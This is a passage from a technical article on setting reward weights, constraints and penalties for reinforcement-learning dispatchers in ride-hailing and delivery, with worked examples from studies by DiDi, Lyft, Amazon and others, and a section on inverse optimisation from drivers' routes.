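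A manager can set this limit without knowing how the simulator scales its rewards, and can check afterwards whether the service met it. If demand grows, further training can adjust the penalty to meet the same limit. A ratio such as 4:1 lacks these advantages, since the same ratio can produce very different service in two cities.

The designer still has to choose how to weight the two waits in the reward and what counts as late. *RAST-MoE-RL* doesn't state the threshold it used for lateness.

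The study also tried limits of 2.5% and 7.5%. The waits were 188 and 538 seconds at 2.5%, 181 and 524 at 5%, and 193 and 531 at 7.5%. With perfect training, loosening a limit can't make the rest of the reward worse, yet both waits were slightly longer at 7.5% than at 5%. The differences are well within the reported standard deviations, so this is probably noise. The study presents the similar results as a sign of robustness, but they could equally mean that the limit hardly affects what the policy does, which would make it a poor control for managers. The tables report average waits but not the share of late requests, so they don't show whether each policy kept to its limit.

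### What a multiplier does, and how it fails

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer asks for the policy with the highest average reward among those whose average cost stays within a limit d. Writing J for the reward and K for the cost, the usual method works with a single expression, called the Lagrangian:

J − λ × (K − d)

The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ for the current policy. When both converge, λ is the exchange rate implied by the limit. The objective still includes a weight, but it is computed during training instead of chosen by the designer.

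In the earlier example of three dispatch policies, A has a wait of 1 minute and a pickup time of 8 minutes, B has 3 and 5, and C has 8 and 4. Suppose the company wants the shortest pickups with an average wait of at most 5.5 minutes, and scores each policy by its pickup time plus λ times its wait, where lower is better. When λ is below 0.2, C scores best, but its 8-minute wait exceeds the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.2, B scores best. Its 3-minute wait is within the limit, so λ falls again.

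The multiplier therefore settles around 0.2 while the policy keeps switching between B and C. Running each policy on half the shifts would meet the limit exactly, but a company that stops training at an arbitrary moment may end up with C alone, which violates the limit. Because each step still optimises a weighted sum, the method never selects policy D (6 minutes and 4.6), even if the company raises the limit to 6 minutes.

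A large step size can also cause oscillation. According to the analysis in *RAST-MoE-RL*, each update near the right value of λ multiplies the remaining error by 1 + ξa, where ξ is the step size and a is the change in the share of late requests for each unit of λ. If an extra unit of λ reduces that share by ten percentage points, a is −0.1. A step size of 5 then halves the error at each update. A step size of 15 overshoots, but by less each time. With a step size of 25, the error grows by half at each update, so λ swings more and more widely. Step sizes below 20 are safe in this example, but nobody knows a in advance. The analysis also assumes that the share of late requests changes smoothly with λ, which is not true when the best policy jumps from C to B.

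An impossible limit causes a worse problem. If the company in the example demanded an average wait of 30 seconds, even A would break the limit, so λ would rise forever and the penalty would eventually outweigh everything else in the reward. The convergence argument for the San Francisco study assumes that some policy can meet the limit, which may be false on a night with too few drivers.

If the company keeps updating the multiplier while the service runs, it will also recover slowly from such a night. With a 5% limit, λ can rise by up to 0.95ξ in one update but fall by at most 0.05ξ, so it takes 19 updates with no late requests to undo one in which every request is late.

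A limit can also be feasible but badly chosen. A limit on the share of late requests treats a request served a minute late the same as one served an hour late. Once a request has passed the threshold, only the ordinary weights on waiting penalize further delay. The limit could also be met even if all the late requests came from one remote district. If the limit is too loose to affect the policy, λ falls to zero and only the original weights apply.

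### Fairness as a weight, driver preference as a limit

*HCRide* (Jiang, Yang and Wang, 2025) uses both methods in one dispatcher, designed to keep passenger waits short and fair and to avoid sending drivers to areas where they don't like to work. It includes fairness as a weighted term in the reward and treats driver preference as a limit.

The reward for an order is

−(1 − α) × wait − α × average of (wait − benchmark)²

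The benchmark is the average wait of all passengers in the same region during the same hour. It is longer where there are many passengers and few drivers want to work, so waits in a suburb don't have to match those in the city centre. Within a region, the term penalises differences in waits between passengers.

The weight α is hard to interpret because it balances a term in minutes against a fairness term in minutes squared. Measuring time in seconds with the same α would give fairness 60 times as much relative weight. The paper doesn't report α.

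The squared gap also penalises service that is faster than the benchmark. For a single passenger, with a benchmark of 5 minutes and an α of 0.5, a 2-minute wait gives a penalty of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, while a 4-minute wait gives 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. The reward is therefore higher for the longer wait, even though it may help nobody else. Penalising only waits above the benchmark would avoid this.

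The method estimates each driver's preferred regions from where they have worked before. The farther a trip ends from the nearest preferred region, the larger its penalty, and a multiplier keeps the total penalty within a limit. But work history is an imperfect measure of preference, because it partly records where earlier dispatchers sent the driver.

Jiang and colleagues tested the system on 1.07 million orders from Shenzhen. A dispatcher that only minimised current waits sent drivers to non-preferred regions on 18.21% of orders, and the researchers set a limit of 15%. Their method reduced the share by 19.5%, which works out at 14.7%. Two versions of the method that defined fairness differently ended at almost the same figure, so the limit seems to have determined the outcome. Two existing algorithms for constrained problems exceeded the limit, at about 15.9% and 16.8%, so including a limit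 in the algorithm doesn't guarantee that the trained policy will stay within it.

Compared with the simple dispatcher, passengers' average waits fell by 5.5%, and the paper's measures of unfairness fell by 13.4% between regions and 16.7% within them. The experiment doesn't show how much better these figures would be without the limit, because the unconstrained methods tested also differ in other ways.

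### Ranking the objectives

Strict priority removes the exchange rate between objectives. A less important objective matters only when options are equally good on the more important one. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) compares this with weighted sums for a simulated delivery robot, which must above all avoid kerbs it can't climb and should also keep off lawns where possible.

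The robot draws 16 candidate paths from a policy that the researchers leave unchanged. Their method shifts each path away from lawns, and corrects the shift whenever it would raise the risk from kerbs. It then discards every path whose kerb risk exceeds the lowest by more than a small tolerance. It filters the remaining paths by lawn risk in the same way, and only then considers progress towards the goal. The table gives averages over three runs of 60 deliveries.

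| Method | Deliveries completed | Distance on lawn | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 44.3 | 9.24 m | 27.2 m |
| Three best weighted sums | 49.7–51.0 | 6.34–6.84 m | 27.4–27.7 m |
| Strict priority | 56.0 | 2.60 m | 36.9 m |

Jia and How attribute the gap to costs that vary in size between routes. A long route can cross far more lawn than a short one, so a weight that keeps kerbs more important than lawn on the short route may not do so on the long one. Strict priority added about 9 metres of driving per delivery because it ranked distance below both other aims. In three of the 180 runs, the robot also steered into a dead end that looked good locally.

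A well-tuned weighted sum did as well as strict priority where the costs hardly varied in size. In a test with a robot arm moving between obstacles, both methods reached 100% success. The weighted sum did so at only one of the weights tried between 0.001 and 1,000, while strict priority did so at every setting of its parameter from 0.1 upwards.

The idea carries over to the three dispatch policies, although the experiments don't involve ride-hailing. If the match wait has strict priority, the company must choose A, however long its pickups are. With a tolerance of two minutes, A and B both qualify, and the company chooses B for its shorter pickups. With a tolerance of five minutes, D also qualifies and has the shortest pickups, so the company chooses it, although no weighted sum would select it. The choice of policy thus depends mostly on the tolerance, and choosing a tolerance is much like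 choosing a limit.

A company can also change the objective with the time of day. *An End-to-End Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Micro-View Order-Dispatching in Ride-Hailing* (2024) rewards short pickup distances in tests that represent quiet periods and driver income in tests that represent peaks. This avoids having to weigh pickup distance against driver income, but somebody has to decide when a peak begins. The reward for quiet periods is minus the total pickup distance of the orders served. Serving nobody would maximize it, so it makes sense only if the dispatcher can't leave orders unmatched.

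### What Lyft and DiDi put into service

Every few seconds, Lyft's dispatcher collects the open requests and free drivers, scores each possible pair, and picks the set of pairs with the highest total score. In the system that Azagirre and colleagues describe, the score is the estimated dollar amount that the trip adds to the driver's earnings over the following hours.

Suppose drivers in Oakland at 7 am can expect to earn $225 over the rest of their shift. A $45 trip takes one of them to a place where drivers can expect to earn another $200. Ignoring discounting and cancellations, the trip is worth $45 + $200 − $225 = $20. If it ended where drivers could expect only $170, it would be worth −$10, and it would be better to leave that rider and driver unmatched. The system can therefore hold a request without an explicit weight on holding.

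This reward is measured in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest, but it counts only the driver's money and has no term for riders' waits in its published form. Long pickups lower the reward because they use up the driver's time, and cancellations lower it because they lose the fare. Of two trips between the same places, the one with the higher fare scores higher, even if the other rider has waited longer.

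Riders nevertheless seem to have benefited. In 2021, Lyft tested the new scoring by switching it on and off for a month across its markets, because two groups of users tested side by side would have shared the same drivers. With the new scores, requests for which the app found no driver fell by 13%, cancellations fell by 3% and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimates the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. These are the company's own figures, but an earnings reward that harmed riders would probably have raised cancellations.

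The Chinese company DiDi uses explicit weights. Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, score each pair of driver and order as

p × (w₁ × fare + w₂ × change in future earnings − w₃ × pickup distance)

where p is the chance that the trip goes ahead. Before weighting, the system converts each quantity to a number between 0 and 1, based on how far it lies above or below the recent average. This solves the problem of units, since metres and kilometres give the same result. It also compresses extreme values. If fares average $10 with a standard deviation of $5, doubling a fare from $25 to $50 raises its converted value only from 0.95 to almost 1. And because averages and spreads change with the market, a fixed weight can stand for a different number of dollars per kilometre from one week to the next.

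The researchers used a search program to find the weights that performed best in a simulator on a target such as total driver income. They required w₁ and w₂ to sum to 1 and let all the weights change steadily over the day.

| Weight on | City I, start of day | City I, end of day | City II, start of day | City II, end of day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | 0.430 | 0.008 | 0.760 | 0.190 |
| Future earnings | 0.570 | 0.992 | 0.240 | 0.810 |
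| Pickup distance | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.220 | 0.550 |

The weight on pickup distance is more than 100 times as large in City II as in City I. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues explain that riders in City II cancel more often, so long pickups are riskier there. They say the weight shifts from fares to future earnings because, early in the day, the system has data on too few trips to estimate future earnings well. These weights are settings that help to reach another goal, not measures of how much DiDi cares about pickups, and copying them to a different city could do harm. Income in City I may also barely depend on the pickup weight, in which case the search could have returned almost any small number.

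A separate part of the system removes rider-driver pairs that are likely to cancel. It adjusts its cut-off to increase a second weighted sum, the share of requests completed plus 0.1 times the share that drivers accept.

DiDi then tested a limited version for two weeks in five cities, alternating it with its existing dispatcher every three hours. The table shows the changes.

| City | Size | Driver income | Requests completed | Requests accepted |
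|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Large | +1.98% | +0.26% | +0.09% |
| II | Large | +1.26% | +0.68% | +0.53% |
| IV | Medium | +0.28% | +0.45% | +0.46% |
| V | Small | −0.74% | −0.82% | −0.87% |
| VI | Small | +0.15% | −1.10% | −0.30% |

Average income across the cities, weighted by the number of requests, rose by 1.34%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the modest gain to an existing dispatcher that was already strong. The average doesn't reflect the results in the small cities. In City V everything got worse, and in City VI drivers earned slightly more but fewer riders got a trip. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suggest that matching only for the present is already efficient where drivers and requests are sparse.

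The test may understate the effect. At Lyft, most measures took two to three hours to settle after each switch, so the engineers needed periods of more than four hours. DiDi's three-hour periods would have left little time to observe the settled system. After DiDi made the algorithm its main dispatcher in one large city in December 2021, one major measure improved by an estimated 5.35% relative to places that had not switched. This is weaker evidence than the alternating test, because DiDi chose the city and other local changes could have contributed.

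## Parcel pickup and meal delivery: the price of lateness, travel and refused orders

DiDi's engineers set their reward weights with a search program. Delivery researchers more often choose them by hand, assigning a penalty to each minute of travel, late pickup or refused order. A few lines of arithmetic can show what kind of service those penalties favour.

### Raising the price of travel

*Integrated Order Dispatching and Routing for Last-Mile Pickup via Deep Reinforcement Learning* simulates parcel collection with records from Cainiao, a Chinese logistics company. Every five minutes the system assigns new orders to couriers. A neural network plans each courier's route, and a search procedure uses the network's cost estimates to decide who gets which order. The system tries to minimise

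α × travel time + φ × time outside the pickup windows

Travel time here means the time each courier takes to reach the last stop. Every customer has a pickup window, and arriving ten minutes early adds as much to the second term as arriving ten minutes late. The researchers kept φ at 1, trained a separate routing network for each of three values of α, and tested them in Shanghai with 20 new orders and 9 couriers. The study's tables don't give a unit for the times.

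| α | Travel time | Time outside windows | Windows missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.37 | 0.83 | 13% |
| 0.7 | 6.40 | 1.34 | 22% |
| 1.1 | 3.22 | 3.92 | 78% |

The next table cross-evaluates the three policies. The study reports only the costs on the diagonal, and the others are calculated from the figures above.

| Trained with α | Cost at 0.3 | Cost at 0.7 | Cost at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.34 | 6.69 | 10.04 |
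| 0.7 | 3.26 | 5.82 | 8.38 |
| 1.1 | 4.89 | 6.17 | 7.46 |

Suppose 0.7 is the right weight. If the company uses 1.1 instead, the cost rises by only 6%, from 5.82 to 6.17, while the share of missed windows rises from 22% to 78%. If it uses 0.3, the cost rises by 15%, even though the share of missed windows falls to 13%. At the right weight, missing 78% of the windows is therefore better than missing 13%, because the couriers travel so much less.

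The loss is small because two large changes nearly cancel. Moving from the 0.7 policy to the 1.1 policy saves 3.18 of travel time, worth 2.23 at a weight of 0.7, but adds 2.58 of time outside the windows, for a net loss of 0.35. The two policies would tie at a weight of about 0.81, so a fairly small increase from 0.7 would make the 1.1 policy better. A manager who watches only the weighted sum would barely notice the change, like the ride-hailing company that looked only at its total cost.

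The weighted sum also measures total time outside the windows rather than the number of windows missed, so missing twenty windows by a minute each adds the same penalty as missing one by twenty minutes. Between the last two policies, time outside the windows roughly tripled and the number of misses grew by a slightly larger factor. The typical miss therefore probably didn't get longer, but far more customers had one. Some of the new misses may be early arrivals, since couriers on shorter routes reach many customers sooner, but the published figures don't separate early arrivals from late ones.

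When evaluated at a weight of 0.3, the policy trained for 0.7 does better than the one trained for 0.3. This holds for all five ways of assigning orders that the study tested, by margins of 2% to 6%. All five use the same routing network at a given weight, so the most likely explanation is that the network trained at 0.3 did not find the best routes for that weight.

This was one test in one city, but the direction of the effect is believable because raising α increased missed windows under all five methods. The value of α at which service collapses is much less certain. With the two methods that refine their assignments by repeated search, most of the increase in missed windows came between 0.7 and 1.1. With the three simpler methods, it came between 0.3 and 0.7, and in one case the share of missed windows jumped from 28% to 84%.

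The number of couriers matters as much as the weight. In another Shanghai test, with 20 orders and α at 0.7, the share of windows missed was 82% with 4 couriers, 65% with 8, 52% with 12 and 10% with 40. The figures for 8 and 12 couriers are both far above the 22% for 9 couriers in the first test. A manager who wants at most 20% of windows missed can't read the right α from the first table, and would do better to state that limit directly, as the ride-hailing study did with a multiplier.

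### What a refused meal costs

A parcel system that must collect every order can only trade travel against punctuality, but a meal delivery service can also refuse orders. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for the Meal Delivery Problem* (2021), Jahanshahi, Bozanta and colleagues trained a dispatcher that may refuse orders and tested it with data from three districts of Istanbul served by the delivery company Getir. The dispatcher receives 45 points minus the delivery time in minutes for each order it accepts and loses 15 points for each order it refuses.

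A 60-minute delivery earns 45 − 60 = −15, the same as a refusal. Taken alone, then, an order is worth accepting if the delivery takes less than 60 minutes. More generally, if accepting earns M − t for a delivery of t minutes and refusing costs p, the dispatcher should accept when

t < M + p

Doubling the refusal penalty to 30 moves the break-even to 75 minutes, and so does raising the 45 to 60. The two changes also have almost the same effect on the best policy as a whole. The dispatcher can't influence how many orders come in, so only the difference in score between accepting and refusing an order matters, and both changes add 15 points to it.

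Future orders lower the break-even because a courier who spends an hour on a distant delivery can't take the nearby orders that arrive in the meantime. If keeping the courier free is worth F points, the dispatcher should accept an order only when t is below 60 − F. With F at 25, for example, it should refuse any order with t over 35 minutes.

The researchers' tests of the discount factor show how strong this effect is. With a factor of 0.1, the dispatcher gives almost no weight to future rewards. Its longest deliveries took 59 or 60 minutes, right at the break-even point for a single order, and the average was about 37 minutes. With a factor of 0.9, the longest took between 30 and 41 minutes and the average was 20 to 22.

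A fixed 60-minute cut-off would therefore be a poor rule for a busy service. In the district of Bomonti, with 220 orders a day and three couriers, this rule refused 61 orders, and the median delivery time was 44 minutes. The trained dispatcher refused 71 orders, but it chose better which ones to refuse and cut the median to 23 minutes.

Jahanshahi and colleagues also varied the 45 in the reward while keeping the refusal penalty at 15, which changes the break-even point for a single order. The table gives the share of orders refused in Bomonti with four couriers.

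| Break-even | 120 orders a day | 170 orders a day | 220 orders a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 min | 15% | 32% | 37% |
| 60 min | 10% | 16% | 29% |
| 75 min | 8% | 13% | 29% |

A higher break-even means fewer refusals, as expected, but at 220 orders a day, raising it from 60 to 75 minutes made no difference. No delivery in any of the nine tests took longer than 38 minutes, so the dispatcher was refusing orders well below every break-even tested. When couriers are this scarce, refusals depend more on the value of the couriers' time than on the penalty set for refusing an order.

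The results are more troubling when there are plenty of couriers. The district of Hisarustu had 141 orders a day. With seven couriers, the 60-minute rule refused no orders and scored 3,322 points, while the trained dispatcher refused about 14 orders, or one in ten, and scored 3,326, a gain of 0.1%.

Even that gain is doubtful, because the published scores of the trained dispatcher seem to leave out the refusal penalty. In an artificial test with 203 orders a day and two couriers, it refused 46.6% of orders and delivered the rest in 24.4 minutes on average. The deliveries alone earn about 2,230 points, which is close to the published score of 2,239. The refusal penalty should have lowered that score by about 1,400 points. If the Hisarustu score has the same omission, the correct figure is about 3,120, and accepting every order was clearly better under the researchers' own reward.

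### The constant added to every trip

A reward can also weight an objective implicitly. In *Deep reinforcement learning for the dynamic vehicle dispatching problem*, Cordeiro and Pitombeira-Neto (2023) reward a ride-hailing dispatcher for each trip with the length of the ride in minutes, which stands in for the fare, plus a constant, b. The constant is meant to encourage the dispatcher to serve more riders, which should indirectly reduce waiting and cancellations.

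The dispatcher receives this reward in equal parts over the whole time the vehicle is busy, which includes the drive to the rider. The reward per minute is therefore

(ride time + b) / (ride time + pickup time)

Cordeiro and Pitombeira-Neto note that a low b favours long trips and a high b favours serving more trips. The preference changes when b equals the pickup time, because the formula's numerator and denominator are then equal and every ride earns one point per minute. The table gives the points per minute for two rides with a five-minute pickup each.

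| b | 10-minute ride | 30-minute ride |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 1.67 | 1.29 |

Below 5, a dispatcher with more requests than vehicles should prefer the long ride, and above 5, the short one. Discounting doesn't change this threshold if the vehicle would go on to serve similar trips, because the reward is spread evenly over the time each trip takes.

The threshold moves with the market because pickups take longer when free vehicles are scarce. A b of 5 slightly favours short rides on a quiet morning, when pickups take three minutes, but favours long rides at the evening peak, when they take ten. Riders making short trips would then be the last to get a car just when they are most likely to need one, even though nobody has changed the reward.

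Cordeiro and Pitombeira-Neto suggest setting b to the platform's fixed fare or finding it by computer search. They tested their dispatcher on Uber and Lyft trips in Brooklyn. With one vehicle for every 200 daily requests, it halved the average wait compared with sending the nearest vehicle and cut cancellations by about 13%. The experiments compared the dispatcher with simple rules but did not compare different values of b. The results are also averages over all riders, which could hide longer waits for short trips.

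### How large a penalty has to be

Penalties can express preferences or enforce rules. Operations researchers often handle a rule by letting the program break it and adding a penalty to the objective when it does. If the penalty is large enough, breaking the rule never improves the objective, and the best solution is the same as if the rule were absolute. Researchers call such a penalty exact.

A fixed penalty per breach has to exceed the most that any breach could gain. In the earlier example of three dispatch policies with a 5.5-minute limit on the wait, policy C breaks the limit, but its pickups are one minute shorter than B's. A penalty equal to slightly more than one minute of pickup is enough to make B the better choice. A penalty of a thousand minutes leads to the same choice, so making the penalty larger than necessary gains nothing.

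A courier who accepts an order can't be sure of delivering it on time, so a penalty for lateness effectively sets how much risk is acceptable. *ORL* (Balaji, Bell-Masterson and colleagues, 2020), a set of test problems from Amazon, includes a simulated driver who chooses among orders worth between 1 and 12 dollars. The driver earns a third of an order's value on accepting it, a third on picking it up and a third on delivering it. Each accepted order that isn't delivered within the promised hour incurs a penalty of 50.

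A 9-dollar order earns 9 if it is delivered on time and 6 − 50 = −44 if the driver picks it up but misses the deadline. Ignoring travel costs, accepting the order has a positive expected reward if the chance of missing the deadline is below 9/53, or 17%. For a 3-dollar order, the limit is 6%. With the same penalty, the chance of on-time delivery must therefore be above 83% for the first order and 94% for the second, although a late meal is probably just as annoying to either customer.

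Without the penalty, the driver could also earn two-thirds of an order's value by accepting it, picking it up and never delivering it. A penalty of just over 8 dollars would be enough to make this unprofitable even for the most valuable orders, and the remaining 42 dollars make the driver more cautious.

The trained policy still misses some deliveries despite the penalty of 50 for each one. Balaji and colleagues report its score with and without the penalty, and dividing the difference by 50 gives about 0.2 to 1.6 missed deliveries per run of 1,000 time steps, depending on map size and the number of orders and pickup points. Raising the penalty to 500 would lower the acceptable risk for the 9-dollar order from 17% to under 2%, but some risk usually remains as long as the driver accepts any orders.

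Very large penalties also make learning harder, because the rare late deliveries add noise that hides smaller differences in reward. Suppose each delivery has a 2% chance of being late. With a $50 penalty, lateness costs $1 per delivery on average, but the cost of a single delivery varies with a standard deviation of about $7. To detect that one kind of order pays $1 more than another, the algorithm has to average over roughly 7², or 49, deliveries. With a $500 penalty, the standard deviation is $70 and the algorithm needs about 4,900 deliveries, a hundred times as many.

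Early in training, when the policy misses most deadlines, a heavy penalty for lateness can also teach it to refuse every order, much as a heavy penalty can teach a self-driving car never to move. In this simulation, the penalty for refusing every order is only 0.1 per time step.

Balaji and colleagues' policy did get past this stage. Its scores were so negative at first that the researchers left the first 3.5 hours of training out of their charts. On the larger problems, the policy was still improving after three days. They didn't vary the penalty, so it isn't clear how much it slowed training.

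Where possible, it is simpler to block forbidden actions than to penalize them. The same simulation limits the vehicle to four orders by removing the pickup action when the vehicle is full, without using a penalty. This works because the program can check the vehicle's capacity at the moment of the decision, whereas whether an order accepted now will arrive on time depends on what the driver does next.

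A strict deadline also doesn't remove the need to choose a weight. *Fast Approximate Solutions using Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Capacitated Vehicle Routing* (Sultana, Baniwal and colleagues, 2021) allows vehicles to serve customers only within a fixed time window, so a customer no vehicle can reach in time gets no service. The reward at the end of a run is therefore the share of customers served, and there are also rewards for individual steps. The deadline turns late deliveries into missed customers, and the designer still has to decide how much extra driving is worthwhile to serve one more.

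### Checking the prices before training

Most of the calculations above need only the reward formula, not a simulator or a trained policy. The designer imagines two outcomes that any sensible person would rank in the same order, computes the reward for each, and checks whether the better outcome gets the higher reward. Knox and colleagues checked nine self-driving rewards this way and found that seven gave a higher value to crashing halfway through a trip than to staying parked.

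A designer can also find the point at which two outcomes earn the same reward. This turns the weights into exchange rates that a manager can judge. The table does this for three of the rewards in this section.

| Reward | This outcome | Counts the same as |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel pickup, α = 0.7 | 10 minutes of travel | 7 minutes outside pickup windows |
| Meal delivery | Refusing an order | Delivering it in 60 minutes |
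| Meal delivery | Refusing an order that would take 20 minutes | Making 40 other customers wait a minute longer |
| Meal delivery | Moving an idle courier for 10 minutes | Delivering one order a minute later |
| Amazon's delivery driver | Missing one deadline | Losing five orders worth 10 dollars each |

The fourth row comes from a small penalty for moving couriers between orders, either back to the depot or towards a restaurant. Jahanshahi and colleagues included it only to discourage pointless trips. Its size seems reasonable for that purpose, but it would be far too low as an estimate of the cost of a courier's time and fuel.

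A manager should look hardest at the third row, where refusing one customer counts as much as making forty others wait a minute longer. This may understate the harm of a refusal, since a customer who can't order may never come back, while few people would notice one extra minute. If the manager thinks a refusal is as bad as a hundred customers waiting an extra minute, the break-even for a single order should be 120 minutes instead of 60. The higher break-even might have prevented some of the refusals in Hisarustu.

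The check can also show that no fixed weight per minute is right. The meal reward subtracts one point for every minute, whether the delivery time rises from 20 minutes to 21 or from 44 to 45. Yet Jahanshahi and colleagues cite a study of a delivery platform in Hangzhou in which late deliveries reduced customers' later orders by more than fast deliveries increased them. A reward that reflected this finding would subtract more for each minute after the promised time than for each minute before it.

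A reward can pass the check and still be unsafe. The check compares only outcomes that the designer thought of, so it would miss a policy that always refuses the same remote neighbourhood if nobody had considered that case. It also doesn't predict what the trained policy will do. The break-even for a single meal order is 60 minutes, but in the discount tests a dispatcher that took future orders into account never let a delivery take longer than 41 minutes.

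It therefore makes sense to repeat the calculation after training, using the service the policy actually provides. In Shanghai, that would mean asking the manager whether halving travel time is worth missing 78% of pickup windows instead of 22%. Even then, the manager may choose a different trade-off from the ones experienced drivers make on the road.

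## Amazon delivery routes: learning the objective from what drivers do

Experienced drivers make trade-offs without writing down any weights. If their routes are good, a company could try to infer the weights from the routes. In March 2021, Amazon and MIT launched a competition with a similar idea, the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge.

*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the challenge data, 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in 2018 around five American cities. Each record gives the stops, the travel times between them, any delivery windows and the order in which the driver visited the stops. Competitors received 6,112 routes, with 148 stops on average, and the organisers kept 3,072 for the final test. Amazon rated each route high, medium or low, based on driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity,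 and used only high-rated routes in the test. According to *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022), 229 teams entered and 48 qualified for the final round.

The task was to predict the driver's order of stops, regardless of the route's length. A perfect match scores 0. Otherwise, the score is the product of how far the predicted order deviates from the real one and the average travel-time penalty for each edit needed to turn one into the other. Swapping two neighbouring houses therefore adds little to the score.

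### Why drivers don't take the shortest route

Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021), in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, describe the winning entry. They also computed the shortest possible tours for 1,107 high-rated training routes and compared them with what the drivers did.

| Tour | Average travel time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | | 0.915 |
| Shortest | 181 min | 0.070 |
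| Shortest that finishes each zone before the next | 187 min | 0.049 |
| As above, with zones in the driver's order | | 0.005 |
| Driver's own | 204 min | 0 |

The zones are small planning areas that Amazon defines, with about seven stops each. Drivers usually finish one zone before starting another, which accounts for about 6 of their 23 extra minutes. A program given the order of the zones can predict the route almost perfectly by this score.

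Drivers know which roads are hard to navigate in traffic and where they can park, as MIT News' *Last-mile routing research challenge awards $175,000 to three winning teams* explains. The average training route includes 3.6 hours of travel and 4.5 hours of planned service at the stops, so a longer drive could save time overall if it makes parking easier. The data don't record parking, so they can't show whether this happens.

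### Inverse optimisation step by step

Inverse optimisation starts from routes that somebody chose and looks for a cost function that makes them the best, or nearly the best. Ordinary optimisation works in the other direction, finding the best route for a given cost function.

Suppose a driver cares about travel time and about stops where parking is awkward. Each route has a penalty equal to its travel time in minutes plus λ for each awkward stop, where λ is unknown. On each of two days, the driver chooses between two routes.

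| Day | Route taken | Route rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 180 min, 4 awkward stops | 165 min, 9 awkward stops |
| Tuesday | 150 min, 5 awkward stops | 170 min, 3 awkward stops |

On Monday the driver accepts 15 extra minutes to avoid five awkward stops, so an awkward stop must count for at least 3 minutes. On Tuesday the driver accepts two more awkward stops to save 20 minutes, so each one counts for at most 10 minutes. Any λ between 3 and 10 is consistent with both choices.

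With thousands of routes and many unknown costs, no one can solve the inequalities by hand. A program needs a loss, which measures how badly the current guess of the costs fits the drivers' routes. The simplest loss is the cost of the driver's route minus the lowest cost of any route, both computed from the current guess. It is zero exactly when the driver's route is optimal under that guess.

If the guess for λ is 1, the objective is 184 for Monday's chosen route and 174 for the rejected one, so the loss is 10. The rejected route has five more awkward stops, so the program should raise λ. With a step size of 0.2, it adds 0.2 × 5 = 1. At λ = 2 the loss is 5, and at λ = 3 it is zero.

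Training with the simple loss stops at the edge of the range, where the two routes tie. And if the program can change every cost, it can set them all to zero, which makes every route optimal and leaves the driver's choice unexplained. Requiring the driver's route to win by a margin fixes both problems. In the example, a 5-minute margin narrows the range for λ to between 4 and 7.5.

Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, use a margin that depends on how different the routes are. Their loss is

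cost of driver's route − minimum over all routes of (cost − number of legs found in only one of the two routes)

A leg is a direct trip from one place to the next. The program learns the cost of each leg, updating the costs one example at a time. It finds the route that achieves the minimum, raises the cost of legs that only this route uses, and lowers the cost of legs that only the driver uses. No cost may fall below zero. Finding the minimum is an ordinary routing problem, so existing software can do most of the computation.

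Real drivers are inconsistent, so there may be no set of costs that makes every observed route optimal. In that case, the program looks for the costs with the lowest average loss.

### What the method learned from Amazon's drivers

Individual addresses rarely appear more than once in the data, and Amazon blurred their locations for privacy. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues therefore learned a weight for each move between zones, separately for each depot. For a new set of parcels, their program first finds the order of zones with the lowest total weight, then the quickest route through the stops that keeps the zones in that order.

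A general version of the method, using only learned costs, scored 0.0535 on the test routes, which would have ranked 11th among the 48 finalists. A second version scored 0.0302, which would have ranked second, behind the winner's 0.0248. The second version used a better training algorithm, but it also included penalties that the researchers wrote after studying the zones' labels. These labels encode larger areas and regions, and drivers tend to finish one area before starting the next.

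The penalties are very large. The method starts from straight-line distances in degrees of latitude and longitude, and adds 1 for each move to a different area. One degree of latitude is about 111 km, so an unnecessary change of area counts as much as a 111 km detour. The penalties therefore work almost like strict priorities, and the learned costs mainly affect the choice among zone orders that already follow the rules.

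Both versions include learned costs, so it is hard to tell how much of the second-place score comes from learning. Cook and colleagues, who won, extracted rules about the order of zones from past routes and gave each broken rule a penalty of 1 or 1,000, without fitting these values. While improving a tour, their program accepted a change only if it shortened the tour without increasing the total penalty, so it didn't need a weight to trade length against penalty.

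Learning seems to need little data. With a fifth of the training routes, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues still scored 0.0334, enough for second place. Random errors averaging 1% of the learned costs worsened the score by only 4%.

The costs that training altered differed from the starting distance by 28.6% on average. A higher cost means that drivers use a link less than its length would suggest, but it doesn't show whether the reason is, for example, a river or a bad junction between the zones. The costs also don't measure how many minutes an awkward stop is worth, so they are of little help in a new city. For zones that don't appear in the training data, the method uses straight-line distance.

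### Learning from a planner's old schedules

*Learn-n-Route* (Canoy, Bucarey and colleagues, 2021) applied a simpler method to a small transport company whose planners often edited the software's routes or reused old ones. The program counts how often a vehicle went directly from one customer to another in 201 daily plans and turns the counts into probabilities. Each leg's score is minus the logarithm of its probability, so the plan with the lowest total score has the most probable combination of legs.

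The researchers then mixed these probabilities with others based only on distance, which are higher for shorter legs. The table shows the results as the share from past plans increases.

| Share from past plans | Planners' legs missed | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary distance minimisation) | 74% | 395 km |
| 0.1 | 29% | 402 km |
| 0.2 | 22% | 413 km |
| 1 | 20% | 421 km |
| Planners' actual routes | 0% | 412 km |

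Pure imitation missed a fifth of the planners' legs and added 9 km to their distance. Canoy and colleagues recommend a share of 0.2. A share of 0.1 also looks attractive because it saves 10 km a day compared with the planners' routes and keeps 71% of their legs.

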